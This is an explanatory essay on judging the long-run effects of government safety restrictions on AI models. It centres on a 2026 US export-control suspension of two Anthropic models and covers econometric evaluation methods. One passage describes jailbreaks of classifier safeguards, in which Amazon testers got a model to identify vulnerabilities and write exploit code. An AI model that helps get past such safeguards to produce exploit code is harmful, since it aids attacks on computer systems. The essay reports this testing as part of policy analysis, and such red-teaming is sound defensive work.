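# Evaluating the long-run effects of safety-motivated restrictions on AI models

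## What restrictions have been placed on AI models for safety?

A safety-motivated restriction is a government measure that limits the training, release, access or use of an AI model and whose stated purpose is to prevent harm. Debate about these measures mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Several governments had written rules for AI before 2026, but the most abrupt intervention came in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on two new models from the San Francisco developer Anthropic. An export control is a legal limit on sending technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to it. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Claude Fable 5, the publicly available model, stayed off for almost three weeks.

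Whether such a measure does good or harm over the years depends partly on exactly what the government restricted, which power it used, and on what terms it lifted the restriction. These details are easily lost. The definition is based on the stated reason for a restriction because real motives are hard to establish. In the June case, the people closest to events still disagree about the motives.

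### What governments can limit, and how

A limit on training stops a developer from building a model, for instance by capping the computing power used to train it. A limit on release controls whether and when a finished model reaches customers. Limits on access keep a model on the market but bar certain people, such as foreigners or children, from using it, while limits on use forbid particular applications, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. These categories can overlap. For example, Commerce wrote its June directive as a limit on access, but it had the effect of a recall.

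How well a government can enforce these restrictions depends on who holds the model's trained parameters, or "weights". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users access the model over the internet through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software call the model. The developer can cut off that access within hours. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model themselves, and an order to the developer does not affect copies that have already been downloaded.

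Restrictions also differ in legal form. A statute applies to every developer in a class, and legislators must debate it publicly before it passes. An agency or official can issue an order under existing powers, so an order can take effect quickly and target a single company. Other arrangements are formally voluntary, and their force depends on what a company expects to happen if it declines.

Three measures from before 2026 give an idea of the range:

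- Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing privacy law and missing age checks, and OpenAI blocked its chatbot ChatGPT there for about four weeks.
- The EU AI Act, a statute of 2024, bans a few uses outright and makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks.
- California's SB 53, a statute of 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves the decision to release a model with them.

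### Executive Order 14409

The American events of 2026 began in April, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking software, to a small group of companies through its Project Glasswing programme. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Mythos could find previously unknown flaws, even in open-source code that experts had examined for decades, and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic wanted the companies behind critical infrastructure to patch their systems before attackers had anything comparable. The programme started with 12 partners, and Anthropic then added about 40 more in consultation with US security agencies.

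On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of it concerns the defence of government networks, but Section 3 affects AI developers. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

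In the text, the 30 days run up to the model's release to those other trusted partners, although many summaries say they run up to public release. A developer that follows the whole sequence could therefore keep the public waiting longer than a month. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) put the access period in the earlier draft at 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. It also lists the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the consultations as a notable change in the signed version.

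Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this design leaves gaps if major developers stay out of the review, if agencies draw the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. Ten days after the signing, however, the government showed that it had another way to stop a model.

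### Four days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block the model from answering when a request looks like harmful cybersecurity work. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still find nothing dangerous.

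A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also warned that probably no developer could make a model proof against every jailbreak.

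Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was also running tests that week. Its researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Then on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about an unrelated subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five more companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

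A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still online when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the time as 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to make either model available to any user abroad or any foreign national anywhere. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

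The directive legally allowed Americans to keep using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. But export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". The directive therefore covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, as well as customers abroad. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many users also reached the model through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned clients that their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents might be passing prompts to Fable 5 without anyone choosing it. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

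*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) correctly described this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model that the public already used widely. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, went too far in calling it the first time that a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. Italy's 2023 order, more than three years earlier, also made a developer withdraw a working product from everyone the order covered, and economists have since used that episode to measure the effects of a ban.

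### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs the export regulations, can use one to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025, about sales to China.

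Applying it to a model was new. Commerce relied on two provisions, both examined in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. Mayer Brown considered the risk real, given outside reports of the models' offensive abilities, but found no precedent for using a rule about a few named countries to require licences for every foreign person worldwide.

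A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, lays out the case that it does not. Someone who types a prompt gets text back and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, whereas a deemed export requires the "release" of technology. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and industry has relied on that position, set out in three published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

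Commerce could argue that access to a model may amount to a gradual transfer of the technology, because a rival can copy much of the model's ability by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the replies, a process known as distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also, with effort, work backwards from finished software to its source code, yet the regulations don't apply the deemed-export rule to finished software. The analogy is fairly strong, though no court had tested it when the essay appeared. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down.

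Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, an ordinary export licence application also goes to the departments of State, Defense and Energy.

### Why did the government act?

The administration's version came first from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. According to Nolan, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In this account, the government then reluctantly imposed the export control. Other officials described hours of calls on Friday before they gave up. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could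 have avoided the situation by pausing access while it investigated.

Anthropic gives a different account of the day. It says the government knew about the June 9 release in advance and raised no objection, then issued an ultimatum without explaining the threat. The letter contained no specifics, and officials offered only verbal evidence. The company called the affair a misunderstanding.

Kessler testified in Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. This was a third account, or at least a different emphasis. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The government has published no such assessment from before June 12.

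Reporters found other possible causes. Semafor's sources described a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. The Washington Post traced the loss of trust to the spring. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Some observers saw a link to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

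These accounts are more compatible than they sound. If the NSA had wanted controls for weeks, Amazon's report may explain the timing of the decision more than the reason for it, and "hours of calls" and "90 minutes" can both accurately describe the same Friday. But nearly all of this information comes from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome, so anyone judging the decision can't be sure which risk it was meant to reduce.

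### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak had unlocked no special capabilities, which it tested by giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one piece of exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Moussouris called the government's reaction "way out of line" with the report's contents.

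If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little, since they could easily get the same help elsewhere, including from Kimi, which could not be withdrawn. Anthropic added that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release.

Officials were worried instead about what a later jailbreak could expose. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Fable 5 is the Mythos model with safeguards added, so even a small jailbreak might show that someone could find a larger one later. A weaker model has no comparable ability for a jailbreak to expose. Anthropic's tests establish what Amazon's prompts extracted, but not how likely a worse breach was. The government's case depends on that likelihood, and the evidence about it is thinner on both sides. Anthropic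 could point to thousands of hours of failed attacks, but it had also said in its June 12 statement that somebody would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled two days later. According to press reports, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

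The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, a second letter from Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to the letter, as reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

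Anthropic also trained a new classifier that stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The new classifier flags ordinary coding and debugging requests more often than the old safeguards did. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to tell how much safety the change added.

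Anthropic's promises about future models will probably outlast the rest of the settlement. It agreed to give government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, to share news of serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Such a scale would have given the two sides a definite standard to argue over on June 12.

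### GPT-5.6 and the question of consent

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied. On June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

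OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that extensive safety testing was fine, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." After further tests and talks, the White House cleared a wider launch, which *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported was set for Thursday, July 9. The limited preview had lasted 13 days.

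No law obliged OpenAI to wait, but it did so two weeks after a competitor lost its best product in one evening. A person familiar with the matter had told Axios after the Fable takedown, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." Under de facto licensing, developers need government consent to release a model although no law requires it. Section 3(c) of the June order disclaims exactly this practice. Asked in July how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily, Kessler did little to dispel that impression, replying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the route in the executive order.

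### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework had been finished by its August 1 deadline, but would not disclose its contents. Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the capability test but not the framework, so many people had expected to read the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The companies at a White House meeting on August 4 accepted the arrangement, but the headline of Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) suggests that smaller laboratories had to guess the rules.

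Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from leaks to Axios, reported in *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open-weight models. During the 30-day review, developers would hold the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. Outsiders could not tell who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government might.

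There is a security reason for keeping the framework secret, since publishing a threshold would reveal something to adversaries about what American agencies fear. But secrecy also makes the framework very hard to evaluate, and a developer without an invitation cannot know whether its next model falls under it. On September 9, a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The White House still had not published it a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

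### The White House Accord

On September 29 the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies made commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* used the phrase "morally binding" instead. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

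The accord does not itself restrict any model, since none has to wait for an auditor's approval. It is relevant because auditors will produce records that could support a later restriction, and because it covers companies such as Meta and Nvidia that were not involved in the June disputes. By the end of September 2026, the federal system consisted of promises, an unpublished review process, and an export power of doubtful legality that Commerce had used once and had not renounced.

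### What an evaluator has to trace

The first effect to evaluate is whether the new classifier and the earlier testing lowered the risk of a serious attack, and for how long. The restrictions also caused delays, with 19 days without Fable 5 and 13 days of limited access to GPT-5.6, which affected people defending computer systems as well as those who might attack them. Policy uncertainty, meaning doubt about which rules will apply, when, and to whom, could reduce investment. Investment could also rise abroad, where European politicians responded to the shutdown by calling for AI that the US government cannot shut off. Displacement, a move of development or use to other countries, developers or models, would change how much a restriction achieves at home. The June directive may also have made later restrictions more likely or changed their form, and this precedent effect is worth taking seriously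 because the GPT-5.6 request followed so quickly. Developers also received unequal treatment. Commerce restricted one company's models by private letter, while OpenAI got a request and developers of open-weight models got an exemption.

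## Compared with what should a restriction be judged?

The effect of a restriction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Evaluators can't observe the counterfactual, so they have to construct it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, warn that any counterfactual is partly arbitrary because it depends on what the analyst believes would have happened. Two people who agree on every fact about a restriction can therefore still disagree about its effect if they assume different counterfactuals.

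The past is the easiest baseline to use, but a poor one for frontier AI, because capability and spending grow quickly whatever governments do. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training) at about 30 in April 2025, and forecast about 165 by the end of 2028. Suppose a new rule discouraged some developers and the count reached only 120. A before-and-after comparison would show a fourfold rise, even though the rule had prevented 45 models.

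The error can also make a restriction look more effective than it was. According to Harrington and colleagues, railway deregulation and other unrelated changes would have cut American sulphur dioxide emissions by about two million tons even without the rules of the 1990 Clean Air Act. Anyone who compared emissions before and after the Act would have credited it with that reduction too.

### The alternative decides the answer

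Imagine that a government suspends a model on January 1 because of a flaw in its safeguards. The developer repairs the flaw, and the model returns on February 1. How much good did the suspension do? That depends on what would have happened instead:

- With no action by anyone, the flaw would have stayed open. The suspension gets credit for every attack the repair prevents, for as long as people use the model.
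- If the developer would have made the same repair by February voluntarily, with the model still online, the suspension prevented only one month of exposure. The cost of a month's lost use is unchanged.
- If officials would otherwise have suspended the model in July, the suspension prevented six months of exposure. Customers would have lost a month's use either way, and probably a more expensive month, since more of them would have depended on the model by then.
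- If the legislature would have passed a law two years later, the suspension protected people in the meantime, but from one model only. The law would have covered every developer and given them notice.

A restriction's effects should be measured against the most likely alternative, but the decision to impose it should be judged against the best alternative officials actually had, even if they would probably not have chosen it. The White House and Anthropic still disagree about whether a voluntary fix was an available alternative in the June 2026 dispute.

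### Choices to make before looking at the data

Harrington and colleagues give an example in which the accuracy of a cost forecast depends on the measure used. A regulator expects a pollution rule to cover 100 plants, cost each of them $200,000 and cut each plant's daily emissions from 100 units to 25. In fact there are 200 plants, and each spends $100,000 to cut its daily emissions from 50 units to 25. The total cost is $20 million, as forecast, but the cost per plant is half the forecast and the cost per unit of pollution removed is 50% above it. An evaluator who picks the measure after seeing these results can therefore report that the forecast was accurate, too high or too low.

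An evaluation should first settle whose outcomes count. If it covers only one country's citizens, it leaves out foreign users who lose access and foreigners whom the restriction protects from attacks. It should also include people who never use AI. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, a person can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt but can't opt out of the effects of a widely deployed AI system on society. The evaluation should also measure what policies actually achieve. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare seven countries by the content of their policies and their readiness to carry them out, but state that they do not estimate policy outcomes, so a country could score well without having prevented any harm.

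The evaluator must also choose the period over which to measure effects. Losing the use of a model for a month is a loss that falls entirely within the first year, while a better safeguard or a habit of asking for permission could matter for ten years. A longer period captures more of a restriction's effects, but it also includes more unrelated events.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest to handle. Suppose a restriction lowers the yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion from 0.5% to 0.4%. The expected saving is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, which could justify a large ordinary cost. But the chance of getting through ten years with no disaster is about 95% without the restriction and 96% with it, so ten years without a disaster would be almost no evidence that the restriction worked. Evaluators have to estimate the risk from other evidence, such as tests of the model. They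 also have to state in advance whether they will count a disaster at its expected cost or give it more weight because societies may not recover from some losses.

These weights can change the conclusion. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes a computer search that scored possible AI policies on harm reduction, cost and public participation. The search selected only a few cheap, highly rated policies when the weights were equal, but a large and varied set when the researchers gave priority to reducing harm.

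### Four ways to estimate the counterfactual

Economists have several methods for estimating what would have happened without a policy. All of them use information from times, firms or places that the policy did not affect, and there are few of these in frontier AI.

An event study measures how an outcome, usually a share price, moves in a short window around an announcement, compared with the movement expected from the wider market. The method works only if the news is a surprise and no other important news arrives in the same window. Kay and Migueis (2025), in *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation*, a Federal Reserve article, explain that surprise is rare because firms react to speeches, drafts and pressure from investors well before a rule takes effect. Firms may even react to rules that apply only to others, because they expect to face similar rules later. AI policy leaks constantly,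 and its events come close together. In June 2026 an executive order, the launch of Fable 5 and its suspension all fell within ten days, so a price movement in that period could have had any of several causes.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. The evaluator subtracts the change in the unrestricted group from the change in the restricted group:

effect = (restricted after − restricted before) − (unrestricted after − unrestricted before)

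This removes permanent differences between the groups and any trend they share. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the restriction, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses this design to study American state laws on AI-generated campaign material. It tests whether candidates used less of this material once their state's law was in force, compared with candidates elsewhere in the same year and candidates in the same state before the law. The statistical model allows for lasting differences between states and for changes common to all states in an election year. There are many states and many more candidates, so one unusual campaign has little effect on the result. A similar study of frontier AI developers would have only a handful of companies to compare, so a single delayed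 product could look like the effect of a policy.

The developers also affect one another. Suppose two developers of equal size would each have grown by 30%. A government restricts the first, and some of its customers move to the second, so the first grows by 10% and the second by 50%. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −40 percentage points. The true effect on the first developer is −20, and the effect on the two together is zero. If the unrestricted developer instead slows down for fear of the same treatment, the method understates the effect. Comparing countries does not remove the problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that geographic limits work reasonably well for pesticides and building codes, but that computing technologies cross borders.

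Synthetic control estimates the effect of a policy that applies to only one unit, such as one country or company. The evaluator takes a weighted average of several unrestricted units, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracks the restricted unit before the policy. The gap between the two after the policy is the estimated effect. In the standard version, the weights are positive and add up to one, so the average can never be higher than its highest member. An average of weaker developers therefore cannot match the leading one, which is the most likely target of a safety restriction. The method also requires that the restriction not affect the unrestricted developers, which is again a problem if customers move between them and the restricted one.

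Bunching is useful where a rule starts at a threshold. If many firms sit just below the threshold and fewer than expected sit just above it, they are probably giving something up to avoid the rule, and the amount of bunching can be used to estimate how costly they think the rule is. Kay and Migueis cite a study that used this method on American banks, which face heavier regulation above certain sizes under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

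The closest thing in AI is a threshold for training compute, the total computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. A US order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. In April 2025 only about 30 public models were above the lower threshold and two above the higher one, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. That is too few to show a pile-up in the distribution, and outsiders have to estimate the compute of many models, which blurs it further. The number of models is forecast to grow, which will help, but by then 10<sup>25</sup> will be an ordinary size.

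Compute is also an imperfect measure of what regulators care about. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that these thresholds count only training and ignore inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer can train a model below the threshold and improve its results by letting it compute longer on each question. Bunching would then show that developers had avoided the rule, but not that they had built less capable models.

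### Italy's ChatGPT ban as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that happens to split similar people or firms into those a policy affects and those it doesn't. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT is the best example so far involving a restriction on AI. The ban lasted from March 31 to April 28. It came without warning and for reasons unrelated to the economy, and it cut off a product that many Italians already used, while people in neighbouring countries kept access.

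Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published the first results within three weeks of the ban. They followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these users, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France. The main measure was whether a user published a "release", a finished version of some software, on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days, compared with an average of 2.4%. This is the source of the claim that the ban halved Italian programmers' output. The effect then disappeared. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change even in those two days, and there was no effect among users who listed no organisation.

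The two economists also compared Italy with other EU countries, using a form of synthetic control, to see whether Italians had got around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day after the ban. Use of a hard-to-block route into Tor, an anonymous browsing network, was about 9% higher over the week. The economists suggested that programmers had lost time trying to regain access.

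A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They studied 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They also measured output more broadly, by whether a user had done any of several productive things that day. The ban had no significant overall effect on this measure, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems in code. Users with newer accounts, treated as less experienced, did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%, but this result was only weakly significant. The evidence was much stronger that their rate of accepted code changes rose, by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.6%. Kreitmeir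 and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often produced faulty code in 2023 and that beginners could not spot the mistakes.

Even these results depend on how time trends are handled. The main analysis estimates separate trends for Italian and foreign users from eight days of data. Without those trends, the overall effect roughly doubles, to a gain of 1.2 points, and becomes clearly significant. The paper describes its estimates as stable across these versions, which is fair for the less experienced users but generous for the overall result.

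Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and found nearly the opposite. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%, with the largest losses among beginners, and reduced the learning of new programming languages by 8.4%. They criticise the four-day window as too short for software work, which goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing.

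This criticism has merit, especially since the gain that Kreitmeir and Raschky found among beginners peaked after two days and then shrank. The longer window is probably a better guide to how a month-long ban affects output. But it also gives other events in Italy more time to affect the result, and the two teams measured output differently.

Share prices offer another kind of evidence, because they reflect what investors expect over many years. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 in Britain and the rest of the EU by industry, size and profitability. They counted firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to generative AI. During the ban, exposed Italian firms returned 8.7% less than their foreign matches. Exposed firms elsewhere in Europe did 4.7%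 better than unexposed ones over the same weeks, so roughly half of that gap is gains the Italian firms missed. Small and young firms also did worse than large and old ones.

The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly, even though the ban apparently shifted value between firms. An investor with shares across the whole market would have lost little.

Anticipation was a problem here too, because authorities in France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations of ChatGPT during April. Investors may have lowered their valuations of the comparison firms as well, which would make the Italian ban's effect look smaller than it was. The team repeated the analysis using only British firms for comparison and found similar results. To check whether exposed Italian firms simply react more strongly to bad national news, they also examined the day in August 2022 when Moody's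 lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. They found no such pattern.

The abstract of the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, that forecasts became less accurate, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. It does not mention the fall in firm value. The 8.7% figure, which still circulates, comes from the early draft.

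### Why effects over weeks do not reveal effects over years

People respond differently to a temporary interruption than to a permanent change. Italian newspapers and officials expected ChatGPT to return, so a firm had little reason to retrain staff, move a team abroad or drop a product. Users could also use a VPN or other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, which stayed available. A ban that lasted for years would have given firms a reason to make these expensive changes and developers time to build substitutes. The short-run losses could therefore be larger or smaller than the long-run losses.

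Other natural experiments cover even shorter periods. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study small investors' trading. It compares five-minute intervals during each outage with the same times on the previous five trading days. This method can isolate what people do when they lose a tool for an hour, but not how they would work if they had never had it.

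Better planning would only partly solve the problem. A government can apply a rule to some firms earlier than others and compare them in the meantime, as American regulators did when stock exchanges switched to decimal prices. But Kay and Migueis observe that the later group usually comes under the rule within a year or two, so the comparison ends before slow effects appear. Decisions about where to build data centres or which safety methods to develop take much longer than trading costs, which respond to a new pricing rule almost at once.

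Share prices reflect expectations further into the future, but these are investors' guesses about private profits. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the share prices of exposed Italian firms in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that the ban had left investors unsure about future rules. If so, a temporary restriction had a lasting effect, but the EU was revising its AI law in the same months, which could be the cause instead.

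These studies of the Italian ban measured the effects of losing access, but none measured the benefits of the restriction. OpenAI returned to Italy with an age check meant to exclude children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their personal data in training. These changes outlasted the ban, but any protection they gave would not appear in GitHub activity or share prices.

### How accurate are forecasts of regulatory cost?

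Nobody can yet observe the long-run effects of an AI restriction, so governments and companies rely on forecasts. Past forecasts in other industries give some idea of how far to trust them. Harrington and colleagues compared regulators' cost forecasts with later estimates for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules, mostly American. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within 25% of it or within the regulator's stated error range. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, too low for two and accurate for five. They could not classify the other six.

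Costs came in below forecast partly because many rules did less than regulators expected. American regulators underestimated the cost of each unit of reduction in pollution or exposure about as often as they overestimated it, but they tended to overestimate the total reduction. For example, after the US workplace-safety agency set a standard for coke ovens in 1976, the industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. When a rule costs less for this reason, it also protects people less.

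In other cases rules really did turn out cheaper than forecast, because firms found better methods. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power-station smoke, captured about 95% of it, while forecasters had assumed 80 to 85%. Cost forecasts were too high for seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives such as tradable permits, which reward firms for finding cheaper methods. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), the journal version of the study, again names unexpected innovation as an important cause of overestimates of unit cost. It attributes errors in the predicted quantity of reductions to poor baselines and incomplete compliance.

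Later reviews found a weaker pattern. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) compiled 34 comparisons from nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, but warned that the rules studied may not be representative. The apparent bias also depends on how the comparisons are summarized. If a regulator forecasts $100 million for each of two rules, and they cost $50 million and $150 million, the total forecast is right. Yet the ratios of forecast to actual cost are 2 and 0.67, and their average of 1.33 wrongly suggests that the regulator tends to overestimate costs.

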